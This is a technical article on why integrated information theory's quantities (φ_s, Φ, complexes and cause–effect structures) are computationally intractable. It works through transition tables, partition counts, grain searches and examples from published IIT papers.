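# The computational intractability of cause-effect structures in integrated information theory

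## What integrated information theory asks to be computed

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with collaborators. By consciousness they mean experience of any kind, such as seeing a blue sky or having a dream. They start from experience itself, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for the processes that produce experience. They list the properties they think every conceivable experience must have, turn each into a requirement on physical systems, and write the requirements as formulas. Anyone with a complete causal description of a system, whether a brain or a circuit board, should then be able to calculate whether it is conscious, to what degree and in what way.

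The formulas require several nested searches, and the number of cases to check grows so fast that exact results exist only for toy networks of about a dozen elements or fewer. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, a review from outside Tononi's group, point out that nobody has yet carried out the calculation on a realistic model of any physical system.

### What the theory claims

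*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) is the reference statement of the theory's current version. It starts from the fact that experience exists and adds five properties. An experience exists for whoever has it (intrinsicality), it is this particular experience (information), it is a single whole (integration), it has definite borders (exclusion), and it has an inner structure (composition). The theory equates physical existence with cause–effect power, which means that something exists physically if it can change other things and be changed by them, and if an experimenter could show this by intervening. The formulas describe this power using only conditional probabilities, and mass, charge and laws of nature do not otherwise enter them.

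Integrated information theory makes three identifications, each of which requires a computation. An experience is present wherever there is a complex, roughly a set of elements that is more integrated as a whole than any other set overlapping it. The quality of the experience, or what it is like, corresponds to the complex's cause–effect structure. The quantity of experience corresponds to Φ (capital phi), a sum over that structure. Observing a system's behaviour is not enough to determine any of these, because networks that behave identically can differ in all three.

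### Units, states and the transition table

The calculation starts from units, which are elements with a small set of possible states, usually two (ON and OFF), that someone can observe and set from outside. A unit could be a logic gate, or a neuron that either fires or stays silent during a short interval. IIT papers use a capital letter for a unit that is ON and a lowercase letter for one that is OFF, so aBC is a three-unit system in which only the first unit is OFF.

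The transition probability matrix (TPM) is a table with one row for each state in which an experimenter could put the system and one column for each state in which it could be one step later. Here is the TPM of about the simplest system there is, a single unit that keeps its state with probability 0.9 and flips otherwise:

| | Next: OFF | Next: ON |
|---|---|---|
| Set to OFF | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Set to ON | 0.1 | 0.9 |

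The entries of the TPM describe what happens after an intervention sets the system to each state, including states it would never reach if left to run by itself. Given the TPM and the current state, everything else is arithmetic, though larger systems require a very great deal of it.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, the online guide that Tononi's laboratory maintains, break the work into six steps, one for existence and one for each of the five properties:

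1. Choose the units and obtain their TPM (existence).
2. Pick a candidate system, which can be any subset of the units, and treat the remaining units as background (intrinsicality).
3. Find the cause state and the effect state that the candidate specifies for itself (information).
4. Partition the candidate and measure how much of its power over its own state disappears. This gives φ_s, the system integrated information (integration).
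5. Do the same for every other candidate and find the complex, the one whose φ_s beats that of all its overlapping rivals (exclusion).
6. Find the complex's distinctions, then the relations among them, and add up their values to get Φ (composition).

The background in step 2 can be anything the candidate depends on but does not contain. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) lists the supply of oxygenated blood and the state of sensory relay cells in the thalamus as likely examples for the part of the brain that supports consciousness.

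### Intrinsic information

One formula does duty in steps 3, 4 and 6, with small changes. For a possible effect state, Albantakis and colleagues define the intrinsic information as

ii = p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of that next state given the current one, and q is the probability of the same next state averaged over all the states to which an experimenter could set the system. The logarithm is the informativeness: how far the current state raises the probability of the effect above chance. The factor p in front is the selectivity: how much of the probability sits on that one state. The product comes in ibits, which are bits weighted by a probability.

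When the unit in the table is ON, p for "ON next" is 0.9 and q is 0.5 (the average of 0.9 and 0.1), so the intrinsic information is 0.9 × log₂(1.8), or about 0.76 ibits. For "OFF next" it is about −0.23. The unit specifies the effect state with the larger value, which here is ON. The calculation for causes is nearly the same. The logarithm compares the probability of the current state given a particular past state with the average probability of the current state. The selectivity is the probability of that past state given the current one, computed with Bayes' rule by treating all past states as equally likely beforehand.

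Multiplying by p penalizes a system for including units that add only noise. A unit that copies its own state perfectly has 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit, and two such units together have 2. If a perfect copier is instead paired with a unit that flips a fair coin at every step, the joint state that the pair specifies has p = 0.5 and q = 0.25. The product is then 0.5 ibits, half of what the copier has alone, whereas a conventional measure of information would have stayed at 1 bit. This penalty partly explains how a complex can have a border instead of including everything connected to it.

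Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) recently changed the definition in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They keep the product above but rename it "intrinsic specification", and they add a second quantity, "intrinsic differentiation", equal to −log₂(p). Intrinsic information is now the smaller of the two, and φ_s cannot exceed it. They argue that a unit that copies itself with certainty never has an alternative without outside intervention, so it cannot make a difference to itself. An experimenter can force it into the other state, but that alternative exists only from the experimenter's perspective. The copying unit scored highest under the old formula when it was perfectly reliable, but its score at that point is now zero, and its maximum, 0.427 ibits, is at p = 0.744. The score of the unit in the table drops from 0.76 to about 0.15.

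The correction gives every fully deterministic system a φ_s of zero. Tononi and Boly (2025) include both requirements in *Integrated Information Theory*, the latest general statement of the theory. The values that Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023 predate the change, and some would be different under the current definition. In a six-unit network that Mayner and colleagues recomputed, the new term determines φ_s when the units' reliability exceeds a threshold, as it did in the 2023 calculation, although the same six units still form the complex.

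### Partitions, φ_s and the complex

Intrinsic information by itself does not show that a candidate is one thing. Two unconnected copiers have 2 ibits between them, and nobody would call them a whole. So the next step is to break the candidate up and see whether anything changes. A partition divides it into parts and replaces the connections between them with random noise, in one direction or in both. In practice this means recomputing each unit's probabilities while averaging over all possible states of the inputs that the partition has severed. The formula then returns with the partitioned probability in place of q:

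φ_e = p × log₂(p / p_partitioned)

A matching quantity, φ_c, covers the cause side, and the smaller of the two values is used. If even one partition leaves the probability unchanged, the logarithm is zero and the candidate is reducible, meaning that it is really several systems considered together. The test is demanding because a partition can cut connections in one direction only. A network fails if any unit only sends signals to the rest or only receives them. More generally, φ_s is zero for any network in which some unit cannot reach another by following the arrows.

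The theory uses the value across the minimum partition, where the system is most weakly integrated. Finding this partition requires a correction for size, because cutting more connections tends to do more damage. Separating six units into two halves in one direction can cut up to nine connections, whereas cutting off the inputs to a single unit affects at most five. Without a correction, the search would tend to isolate single units and miss a real division between two halves. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each partition's value by the number of connections it could affect, choose the partition with the lowest ratio, and report its undivided value as φ_s.

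A complex is a candidate whose φ_s exceeds that of every other candidate that shares a unit with it. In one six-unit network, the whole has a φ_s of 0.15, but a subset of four units has a φ_s of 0.27, so the complex is that subset rather than the whole. Once a complex is found, the search repeats among the remaining units.

### Three units worked through

Albantakis and colleagues introduce all this with an example small enough to follow by hand. Three units, currently in the state aBC, influence one another through weighted connections. Each unit is a noisy threshold element. It turns ON with a probability of about 0.98 when all its inputs are ON and about 0.02 when all are OFF, and the probability follows a smooth curve between these extremes. The TPM has eight rows and eight columns. The seven candidate systems are the three single units, the three pairs and the whole.

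With C as background, the pair aB could have come from any of four states and could go to any of four. Intrinsic information is highest for Ab in both sets, so the pair's cause and effect states are both Ab, with A ON and B OFF, the reverse of its current state. In Tononi and Boly's account, the pair is most weakly joined by the connection from a to B. Noise on that connection loses the pair 0.17 ibits, so its φ_s is 0.17. The whole system aBC has a φ_s of 0.13, and the single unit a has 0.04. The pair is the complex because its φ_s is higher than that of every other candidate that overlaps it.

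The preprint of the same paper, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), gave the figure for a as 0.06. In the preprint, the authors held the background units fixed in their current states throughout. In the published version, they do this only for effects, and for causes they average over the states the background could have been in one step earlier, given the system's current state. This probably accounts for the difference. The ranking is the same either way, but a technical decision about the background can change a value by a third, which could change which candidate ranks first when the values are closer.

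### Distinctions, relations and Φ

The next step is to derive the complex's cause–effect structure, which the theory's proponents call unfolding. This means going through the subsets of the complex one at a time, each treated as a mechanism. For each mechanism, one searches separately for the set of units over which it has its most irreducible cause and the set over which it has its most irreducible effect. These sets are its purviews, and they need not include the mechanism's own units. As before, intrinsic information determines a state for each possible purview, and a minimum partition, now between mechanism and purview, gives a φ value. The cause and effect purviews are the ones with the highest φ, and the smaller of their two values is φ_d.

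To be a distinction, a mechanism with a positive φ_d must also agree with the complex as a whole. In the example, the pair aB specifies A ON and B OFF, so a mechanism whose strongest effect was to turn B ON would be excluded. The complex aB has three possible mechanisms (a, B and the two together), and each has its own irreducible cause and effect.

Relations describe how distinctions overlap. Two or more distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. In the example, the distinctions of mechanisms a and aB are related because each specifies "B OFF" as both cause and effect. Computing a relation's strength, φ_r, requires no new partition of the network. One divides each distinction's φ_d evenly among the units in its purviews, multiplies by the number of units the relation shares, and takes the lowest result among the distinctions involved. A distinction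 with a φ_d of 0.6 and three units, two of them shared, would give 0.4, and φ_r would be lower than that if another distinction in the relation gave a smaller result.

IIT explains what experiences are like mostly through relations. Barrett and colleagues explain that in a grid of neighbouring units, the connected patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots one can pick out in the visual field, and IIT's proponents take this to be why space feels extended. Φ is the sum of all the φ_d and φ_r values.

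Nearly every step in this procedure selects a largest or smallest value. Tononi and Boly base this on two philosophical principles, "what exists is what exists the most" and "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The first requires maximising over states, purviews and candidate systems. The second requires minimising over partitions and taking the weaker of cause and effect. Finding each maximum or minimum requires a search, and because the theory's proponents want a unique answer for every system, they cannot stop at a good candidate.

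### φ_s and Φ are different numbers

Writers on IIT often speak of "phi" as though there were one quantity. The small one, φ_s, settles whether there is a complex and where its borders lie. The large one, Φ, measures the structure inside a complex that the search has already found. They need not even rise and fall together, as the values that Albantakis and colleagues computed for four networks show:

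| Complex | Units | φ_s (ibits) | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin counter, first design | 3 | 2 | 21.01 |
| Coin counter, second design | 3 | 2 | 3.64 |
| Ring in which each unit copies its neighbour | 6 | 1.74 | 7.65 |
| Densely connected network | 5 | 1.1 | 22.26 |

The ring has the higher φ_s of the last two and about a third of the Φ. It is hard to break without consequences, because every link matters, but only its single units form distinctions, and so there is little structure to add up. The coin counters are tollbooth circuits that open a gate after eight coins. They have the same input–output behaviour, pass through equivalent sequences of internal states and have the same φ_s, yet their Φ values differ almost sixfold. (They are also deterministic, so under the 2025 definition φ_s would be zero for both.)

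A third design for the same tollbooth has connections running only from one unit to the other two. Its φ_s is zero, and it splits into three one-unit complexes. One-way connections also matter to the "unfolding argument", an objection to IIT that is unrelated to unfolding a cause–effect structure. Its proponents take a recurrent network, one with loops, and spread the loops out into successive layers, which produces a feedforward network with the same behaviour and a φ_s of zero. They conclude that no behavioural experiment could support the claim that one is conscious and the other is not. Albantakis and colleagues accept that such a conversion is always possible for discrete systems, but conclude instead that behaviour is a poor guide to experience.

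How much computation a claim requires depends on whether it concerns φ_s or Φ. One can show that a piece of hardware is not one conscious whole by finding a single partition that makes no difference to it, or a single overlapping candidate with a higher φ_s, without listing any distinctions or counting any relations. Claims about how much experience the hardware's parts might have, or what it would be like, require the cause–effect structure. Tononi and Boly hold that IIT can already prove that present-day computers would not experience what we do even if they did everything we do, and such a proof has to rest on far less than a full calculation.

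## The input: transition probabilities and the choice of units

IIT's formulas start from a transition probability matrix (TPM) and a current state, and a TPM presupposes a choice of units. The TPM is hard to obtain because it grows exponentially with the number of units. Choosing the units is also hard, because the theory requires the ones that give the highest φ_s rather than the most convenient ones, and finding them takes a separate search.

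### The size of the table

A system of n binary units has 2^n states, so a TPM with a row and a column for every state has 2^n × 2^n entries. A smaller table is enough if the units are conditionally independent, meaning that once the present state of the whole system is known, one unit's next state gives no further information about another's. The probability of a joint next state is then the product of the units' separate probabilities, so each row only has to list each unit's probability of being ON next, and the table has n·2^n entries. PyPhi, the open-source Python reference implementation of IIT's definitions, uses the smaller table throughout, according to its documentation page *Transition probability matrix conventions*.

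| Units | States | Entries, full table | Entries, smaller table | Storage, smaller table | Time to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 10,240 | 82 kilobytes | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10^12 | 20,971,520 | 168 megabytes | 29 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^13 | 352 terabytes | 3,500 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 10^33 bytes | 4 × 10^21 years |

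The storage figures allow eight bytes per number. The times assume an experimenter who sets the system to each state 100 times, at a millisecond a trial, and reads all the units at once. (This is generous, since 100 trials still leave a standard error of up to 0.05 in each probability.)

Some tables lack the property that makes the saving possible. PyPhi's *Conditional Independence* gives the example of two units which, when exactly one of them is ON, either stay as they are or swap states, with equal probability. Each unit then has a 50% chance of being ON next, but the two are never ON together. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 25% to each of the four joint states, including two that never occur. PyPhi raises an error for such a table. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues justify the requirement in *Intrinsic units* (2026, first circulated in 2024) on the grounds that a complete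 causal model has no instantaneous causation, so the units' next states must be independent given the current state. On this view, a remaining correlation indicates that the model omits something, such as a variable that determines whether the units swap.

### Measuring a brain, reading a circuit

Each row of the table represents an intervention. Watching the system run isn't enough, partly because two units that respond to the same outside source can look as if one were acting on the other. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each is a binary unit, the number of rows has about 26 billion digits, and no experimenter can put a whole brain into even one chosen firing pattern. The brain would also change during the test, since learning alters its connections. Marshall and colleagues treat the TPM as fixed but call this a convenient assumption, and they expect a real TPM to change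 at every update.

So researchers instead build a model by choosing a rule for each unit, for example that its chance of firing rises smoothly with its inputs, and calculate the table from those rules. The table is exact for the model, but it describes the tissue only as accurately as the model does. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a practical causal model will be incomplete and won't describe the smallest units. Marshall and colleagues also accept that nobody will identify a real complex from full knowledge of its microphysical TPM, and that their principles can at most guide the search for candidates.

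The transition probabilities of a digital circuit are much easier to obtain, because its designers have already written the rules. A NAND gate is OFF after both its inputs were ON and is ON otherwise, a rule that fits in a four-line table. A unit with k inputs needs 2^k lines, however large the circuit is. A hundred two-input gates therefore need 400 numbers and a wiring list, where the table above has 1.3 × 10^32 entries, and a million gates need four million numbers and a wiring list. One pass through the gates is enough to compute any entry of the full table from this description. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analyses a basic stored-program computer built from simple Boolean units, whose design supplies the rules in this way.

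Some calculations on the table can be long even when its description is short. The intrinsic information of a candidate system compares the probability of a next state with its average over all present states. In a deterministic circuit, that average is the fraction of present states that lead to the next state, and finding it means counting the solutions of a set of logical equations. Computer scientists know no fast general method for this, even when each equation involves only two or three variables. The wiring list is more useful for questions that do not require averaging over all states, such as whether every gate can influence every other.

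The design also omits the gates' error rate, which matters under the current definition of φ_s. A fully deterministic system now has a φ_s of zero, so a nearly deterministic one has very little. If each of a million gates errs independently once in 10^15 steps, −log₂ of the probability that all of them behave correctly is about 1.4 × 10^−9, and φ_s for the million gates as one system cannot exceed that many ibits. This limit holds only if gates are the right units. Mayner and colleagues point out that larger units can have real alternatives even when the small units inside them are almost deterministic, because many different small-scale states count as the same large-scale state.

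### Counting the possible grains

A gate consists of transistors, and a transistor consists of many atoms. At a larger scale, one could treat a whole adder or memory bank as one unit. For the brain, Albantakis and colleagues list regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, parts of cells, molecules, atoms and quarks as possible units, with time steps from minutes to microseconds. They choose the units and time step the same way they choose a system's borders, by finding which choice gives the highest φ_s.

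Marshall and colleagues use "micro units" for the smallest units that anyone could observe and set, and "macro units" for larger units built from them. The definition of a macro unit specifies which micro units it contains, how many small time steps make up one macro time step, which histories of its constituents count as ON and which as OFF, and which background units may carry its influence. Macro units in the same system may have different grains, so a complex could in principle include both single neurons and groups of neurons as units.

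The number of ways to divide n units into groups is called a Bell number. Three units can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Ten units can be grouped in 115,975 ways, twenty in about 5.2 × 10^13, and a hundred in about 4.8 × 10^115. These figures assume that every unit belongs to the system. If some may stay outside as background, the count for ten units rises to 678,569.

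Each group then needs a mapping from what its constituents do to the state of the macro unit. A group of k binary constituents has 2^(τk) possible histories over τ steps, and each history may count as ON or OFF. Leaving out the two mappings that never change, Marshall and colleagues arrive at 2^(2^(τk)) − 2 possibilities:

| Constituents | Steps | Possible histories | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
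| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

Enumerating the groupings is therefore the less demanding part of the search. Swapping the labels ON and OFF makes no real difference, which halves the number of mappings but helps little. A time step of several updates adds a further choice, because influence can then travel from one macro unit to another through the background. Each background unit may serve one macro unit or none, so two macro units and ten background units have 3^10, or 59,049, possible arrangements. The time step τ can also be any positive whole number. Marshall and colleagues argue that repeated merging must end because macro units cannot overlap, but this limits the groupings and does not by itself limit the length of the time step.

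The count would be larger still if macro units could have three or more states. Marshall and colleagues allow exactly two, because they argue that a unit with more would need internal machinery to tell them apart. That machinery would add cause–effect power that the partitions could not test. Oddly, the rule implies that if the brain's units are, say, minicolumns (narrow columns of neurons in the cortex), a change in firing rate that doesn't switch any minicolumn ON or OFF would make no difference to experience, however much it affected the rest of the brain.

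Working with larger units still requires the micro TPM, because the macro TPM is derived from it. In this framework, setting a macro unit to ON means setting its constituents to every history that counts as ON, with equal weight, and averaging the outcomes. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) list the difficulty of obtaining a TPM at the right grain and the explosion in the number of candidate grains among the reasons exact values of Φ are infeasible to compute for realistic systems.

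### Units that hold together

If any group of components could be a unit, one could declare unrelated components a single unit and build a complex from it. Marshall and colleagues therefore require a unit to be "maximally irreducible within", which means that the group's φ_s, calculated by treating the group as a candidate system, must be higher than that of any system one could build from part of it. Unlike a complex, a unit need not have a higher φ_s than larger or partly overlapping systems, because it is only a component of a complex.

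They illustrate this with four units in a square, where each unit strongly influences its horizontal neighbour. With no vertical connections, a vertical pair has a φ_s of zero and cannot be a unit. Adding very weak vertical connections raises the pair's φ_s to 0.005, which is still too low because each member alone has 0.024. The pair qualifies only when the vertical connections are much stronger.

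The condition removes many groups from the search, but checking whether a group meets it requires the φ_s of every valid system inside that group. Those systems can contain macro units, which must first pass the same test, so Marshall and colleagues work upwards from the micro units in rounds. Building units in levels can greatly reduce the number of mappings to consider. A unit made directly from four micro units has 65,534 one-step mappings, while one made from two pairs whose mappings are already settled has 14.

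Their smallest example of a larger grain having a higher φ_s than a smaller one uses two units, A and B. Each turns ON with probability 0.95 if both were ON before, and otherwise with probability 0.05 or 0.06. As a system of two micro units, the pair has a φ_s of 0.005, and each unit alone has zero, so the pair may form a macro unit. They tried all 14 one-step mappings. In the mapping with the highest φ_s, the macro unit is ON only when A and B are both ON, and its φ_s is 0.788, more than 150 times the value for the pair of micro units.

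That result no longer holds under the revised formula for φ_s. Mayner and colleagues recalculated the example and varied the noise, which is 0.05 in the rule above. The larger grain now has the higher φ_s only if the noise exceeds 0.096. At the original setting, the macro unit, once OFF, stays OFF more than 99% of the time and so has almost no alternatives. This caps its φ_s at about 0.004, just under the pair's 0.005. The choice of grain can thus depend on noise levels that a circuit diagram does not show and that an experimenter would have to measure precisely.

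*Intrinsic units* does not complete the search in its two larger examples. In each, it tests one promising choice of mappings and reports the resulting φ_s as a lower bound. Four micro units, grouped into two pairs, reach 1.004 under the 2023 formula, compared with at most 0.044 for any set of micro units. Eight micro units, grouped into two sets of four over two time steps, reach 1.118, compared with 0.135. One grain with a higher φ_s is enough to rule out the micro grain, but identifying the grain with the highest φ_s requires ruling out all the others. That was impractical with eight units, where each group has about 10^77 possible mappings.

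### Whether there is a definite input at all

All of this assumes that, at the finest grain, there is a finite set of units with a definite TPM. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that general physical systems do not provide one, and that for many systems Phi therefore has no definite value. They set aside computing time, and allowed that a physical system might in some sense carry out its own maximisation over grains even if no observer could. They directed their argument at IIT 3.0, the 2014 version, and their three objections have fared differently since.

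One objection was to the older formula's use of a distance between states. The formula compared probability distributions by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For binary units, one can count the units that differ. For units with more states, there are several reasonable choices, and nothing in the theory determines which to use. The distance between (0, 0) and (3, 4), for example, is 7, 5 or 4 depending on the convention. The current formula needs no distance because it compares probabilities of a single state. Albantakis and colleagues argue that their measure is the only one of this kind with the properties the theory needs, including the penalty for noisy units. The objection in its original form no longer applies, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues base their 2026 restatement on the other two. They still ask for a proof that the whole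 procedure is the only one consistent with the axioms. The revision by Mayner and colleagues kept the measure but changed the formula around it, which suggests that proving the measure unique would not prove the whole procedure unique.

Another complaint was that IIT's averages give every state equal weight, which is impossible for a continuous quantity with an unlimited range. Barrett and Mediano's example is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no exact upper or lower limit. One could divide the voltages into a finite number of bins, but would then have to show that there is one correct way to do so and that Φ does not grow without bound as the bins get finer. The rule that units have exactly two states partly answers this, since it forbids adding ever more states to a unit, but it assumes that whatever looks continuous consists of binary units at a finer scale. Barrett, Milinkovic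 and colleagues reply that the most successful fundamental theories in physics describe continuous fields. They grant that space and time might be discrete at the Planck scale, far below anything observable, but note that IIT does not base its discrete units on any such finding.

The remaining objection is that a TPM gives the probability of the next state from the present state alone, whereas many systems have memory, so their past matters too. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step, which they label ON when it is above some threshold and OFF otherwise. A number just above the threshold has a 50% chance of being OFF at the next step, and any higher number has no chance. The probability of going from ON to OFF therefore depends on how likely each position above the threshold is, and the positions cannot all be treated as equally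 likely because there are infinitely many. Brain activity has this sort of memory at many scales, from electrical recordings at the scalp to currents through single membrane channels. Because Φ requires a maximum over all grains, Barrett and Mediano conclude that it is undefined if even one grain has memory.

They considered giving equal weight to all possible past histories, and found that for systems like the random walk the result may not converge as the histories get longer. Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021 using entire future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues answer that IIT also requires predicting one part of a system while knowing nothing about the present state of another, and that when the system has memory, a probability distribution over the other part's present state does not determine the prediction.

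*Intrinsic units* contains a better reply, although Marshall and colleagues do not present it as one. They derive a macro unit's TPM from the micro TPM rather than estimating it from the unit's own behaviour, and they give equal weight to every small-scale history that counts as the macro state in question. If the random walk had a finite number of positions, this rule would give a definite probability of going from ON to OFF, even if the coarse description has memory. A procedure for maximising over all grains now exists for finite networks of binary units, though it is too slow to be practical, so Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody has ever investigated how to do this. Their claim remains true of brains and of chips, whose voltages are continuous and whose gates are a designer's choice of unit.

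The argument therefore depends on whether the physical world has a finite, memoryless bottom level, as IIT assumes. Barrett and Mediano suggest rebuilding the theory on continuous fields, with the electromagnetic field as the likely substrate of human consciousness. This would remove the need to search for a grain, but nobody has yet written the formula for such a theory.

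## The search for the complex: subsets and partitions

Once the units and their TPM are settled, finding the complex takes three nested searches. The outermost covers every candidate system. Any non-empty subset of the units is a candidate, so a network of n units has 2^n − 1 of them. For each candidate, the calculation goes through the possible cause and effect states, and then through the ways of partitioning the candidate. Albantakis and colleagues write of "multiple, nested combinatorial explosions", and at this stage the partitions account for most of the computation.

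### One candidate, step by step

Take a candidate of n binary units in state s. It could move to any of 2^n effect states and could have come from any of 2^n cause states. The calculation finds the intrinsic information of each and keeps the effect state, e, and the cause state, c, with the most. These two maximum values can differ considerably. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the current way of computing φ_s, gives an example with four deterministic units that have 4 ibits on both the cause and effect sides. When one unit is given the same input–output rule as another, two past states can lead to the present one, and the cause side drops to 1.5 ibits, while the effect side drops only to 3.

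The states e and c stay fixed while the partitions vary. A partition θ divides the candidate into two or more parts and gives each part one of three labels, according to whether it severs the part's inputs, its outputs or both. With the severed inputs averaged out, the losses on the effect and cause sides are

φ_e(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p_θ(e | s) ]

φ_c(θ) = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p_θ(s | c) ]

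where p(e | s) is the probability of e given s, and p_θ is the corresponding probability after the partition. Negative values count as zero. The smaller of the two losses is φ_s(θ), the loss for that partition.

The correction for the size of the cut divides each loss by a normaliser:

N(θ) = Σ |S_i| × |X_i|

Each part contributes to N(θ) the product of its size, |S_i|, and the number of outside units that can no longer influence it, |X_i|. Marshall and colleagues prove that N(θ) is also the largest loss the partition could cause in any system of that size. If a unit loses k inputs, its new probability is an average over 2^k input states. The actual state is one of them, so the average is at least 1/2^k of the old probability, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of old to new is at most k. Each severed connection therefore accounts for at most 1 ibit of the loss.

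The minimum partition has the lowest ratio φ_s(θ)/N(θ). If several partitions tie, φ_s is the largest of their undivided losses.

A ring of six units, each copying its neighbour without error, is simple enough to analyse by hand. Its current state determines both its next state and its previous one. Severing a link reduces the probability of one unit's state from 1 to 1/2, a loss of exactly 1 ibit.

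| Partition of the ring | Loss (ibits) | N(θ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to one unit | 1 | 5 | 0.200 |
| Two arcs of three, one direction | 1 | 9 | 0.111 |
| Two arcs of three, both directions | 2 | 18 | 0.111 |
| Three arcs of two, all directions except from one arc to the next | 2 | 20 | 0.100 |
| Three arcs of two, all directions | 3 | 24 | 0.125 |
| All six units apart | 6 | 30 | 0.200 |

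The lowest possible ratio is 0.1. A few other three-part partitions tie with the one in the table, but they also give 2 ibits, so φ_s is 2 under the 2023 formula. If each unit copies correctly about 98% of the time, the same calculation gives roughly 1.7, consistent with the 1.74 that Albantakis and colleagues report for their ring.

The minimum partition can take different forms even in networks of four units. Marshall and colleagues wired four noisy units in three ways and compared φ_s with the intrinsic information of the whole. In a symmetrical network, two partitions tied for the minimum, each dividing the units into two pairs and cutting the connections between them in both directions, and φ_s was 48% of the intrinsic information. With three closely linked units and a fourth on the edge, the minimum partition cut only the connections from the fourth unit to the others, and φ_s was 10%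 of the intrinsic information. With two strongly linked pairs and weak links between them, the minimum partition cut the weak links in both directions, and φ_s was 21%.

Griffith (2026) points out in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* that, under the 2023 formula, the loss from a partition can exceed the whole intrinsic information. One of his examples is a pair of units that both turn ON when exactly one of the two was ON before. The pair's cause side has 0.5 ibits of intrinsic information and loses 1 ibit when partitioned. Because the two units always agree, chance alone gives their current state a probability of 1/2, but the partition feeds them independent noise and lowers the probability to 1/4. Mayner and colleagues rule this out in their revision by capping φ_s at the intrinsic information. Computing the cap requires the search over states but no partitions.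 A single unit has no parts to separate, so they set its φ_s equal to its intrinsic information.

### Counting the partitions

Write S(n,k) for the number of ways to split n units into k parts. Each part carries one of three labels, so the number of labelled partitions is

Σ S(n,k) × 3^k, for k from 2 to n.

Three units split into two parts in three ways and into three parts in one way, which gives 3 × 9 + 1 × 27 = 54. The problem is the same as placing n labelled balls in boxes of three colours, and OEIS's *A027710*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the totals up to 21 balls. (Its figures are higher by 3, because they include the case where everything stays in one box.)

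| Units | Candidates | Labelled partitions of the whole | Distinct cuts of the whole | Labelled partitions, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 54 | 22 | 81 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,863 | 1,061 | 4,023 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 48,718,566 | 40,124,922 | 149,139,882 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.40 × 10^18 | 1.36 × 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^18 |

There are fewer distinct cuts than labelled partitions because different labels can sever the same connections. Under the published definition, a connection between two parts survives only if it runs from a part that has lost its inputs to a part that has lost its outputs. Two parts can be labelled in nine ways. Seven of these sever every connection between them, and the other two each leave the connections in a different direction. Counting each distinct cut once replaces 3^k in the sum with 3^k − 2^(k+1) + 2. This saves 43% of the work for five units, 18% for ten and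 about 3% for twenty.

Griffith describes the search for the minimum partition as O(n!), meaning that it grows no faster than the factorial of n. This upper bound is correct, although the number of labelled partitions exceeds n! for systems of up to 18 units.

The last column of the table gives the total number of partitions across all candidates in the network. For 20 units, there are more than a million candidates, but the total is only about 4.5 times the number for the whole network alone, because small candidates have few partitions. Skipping small candidates therefore saves little computation.

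Testing a single partition can be quick. Once e and c are fixed, a unit's new probability depends only on which of its inputs the partition severs, so a program can compute all these probabilities in advance. For 20 units there are about 10 million of them on each side, and each partition then takes about 20 lookups per side. But there are so many partitions that, even at a million per second, a network of 10 units would take two and a half minutes, one of 15 units seven months, and one of 20 units 200,000 years.

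Testing fewer partitions reduces the computation but can make φ_s too low or too high. Albantakis and colleagues allow any number of parts and all three labels, whereas the *partition* page of PyPhi's documentation lists several schemes. Some cut the system into two parts in one direction only, which leaves 1,022 cuts to test for ten units. For the copying ring, these cuts give a φ_s of 1 instead of 2 because they leave out the three-part partitions that have the lowest ratio. A scheme that always severs both directions would find a loss in a network where one unit only receives signals, though the true φ_s there is zero. A published value of φ_s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which partition scheme was used.

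### Dividing a network into complexes

Many overlapping candidates usually have a positive φ_s. If each had its own experience, one neuron could belong to millions of experiences at once, with slightly different borders. To give each experience definite borders, the theory selects the candidate with the highest φ_s among those that overlap.

Marshall and colleagues turn this into a recursive procedure. It identifies the candidate with the highest φ_s in the network as a complex and discards every candidate that shares a unit with it. The procedure then repeats with the remaining candidates until none are left. Units in a complex still serve as background for the others, so φ_s values do not change between rounds and the repetition adds almost no computation.

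One published example has eight units and therefore 255 candidate subsets. Units A to E form a loop with strong connections, F is connected mainly to itself, and G and H are connected mainly to each other. The procedure finds three complexes in this order: F, with a φ_s of 0.49, the loop, with 0.12, and the pair GH, with 0.06. To be a complex, the loop must have a higher φ_s than the 247 other candidates that overlap it, including the loop with G added and the loop without A.

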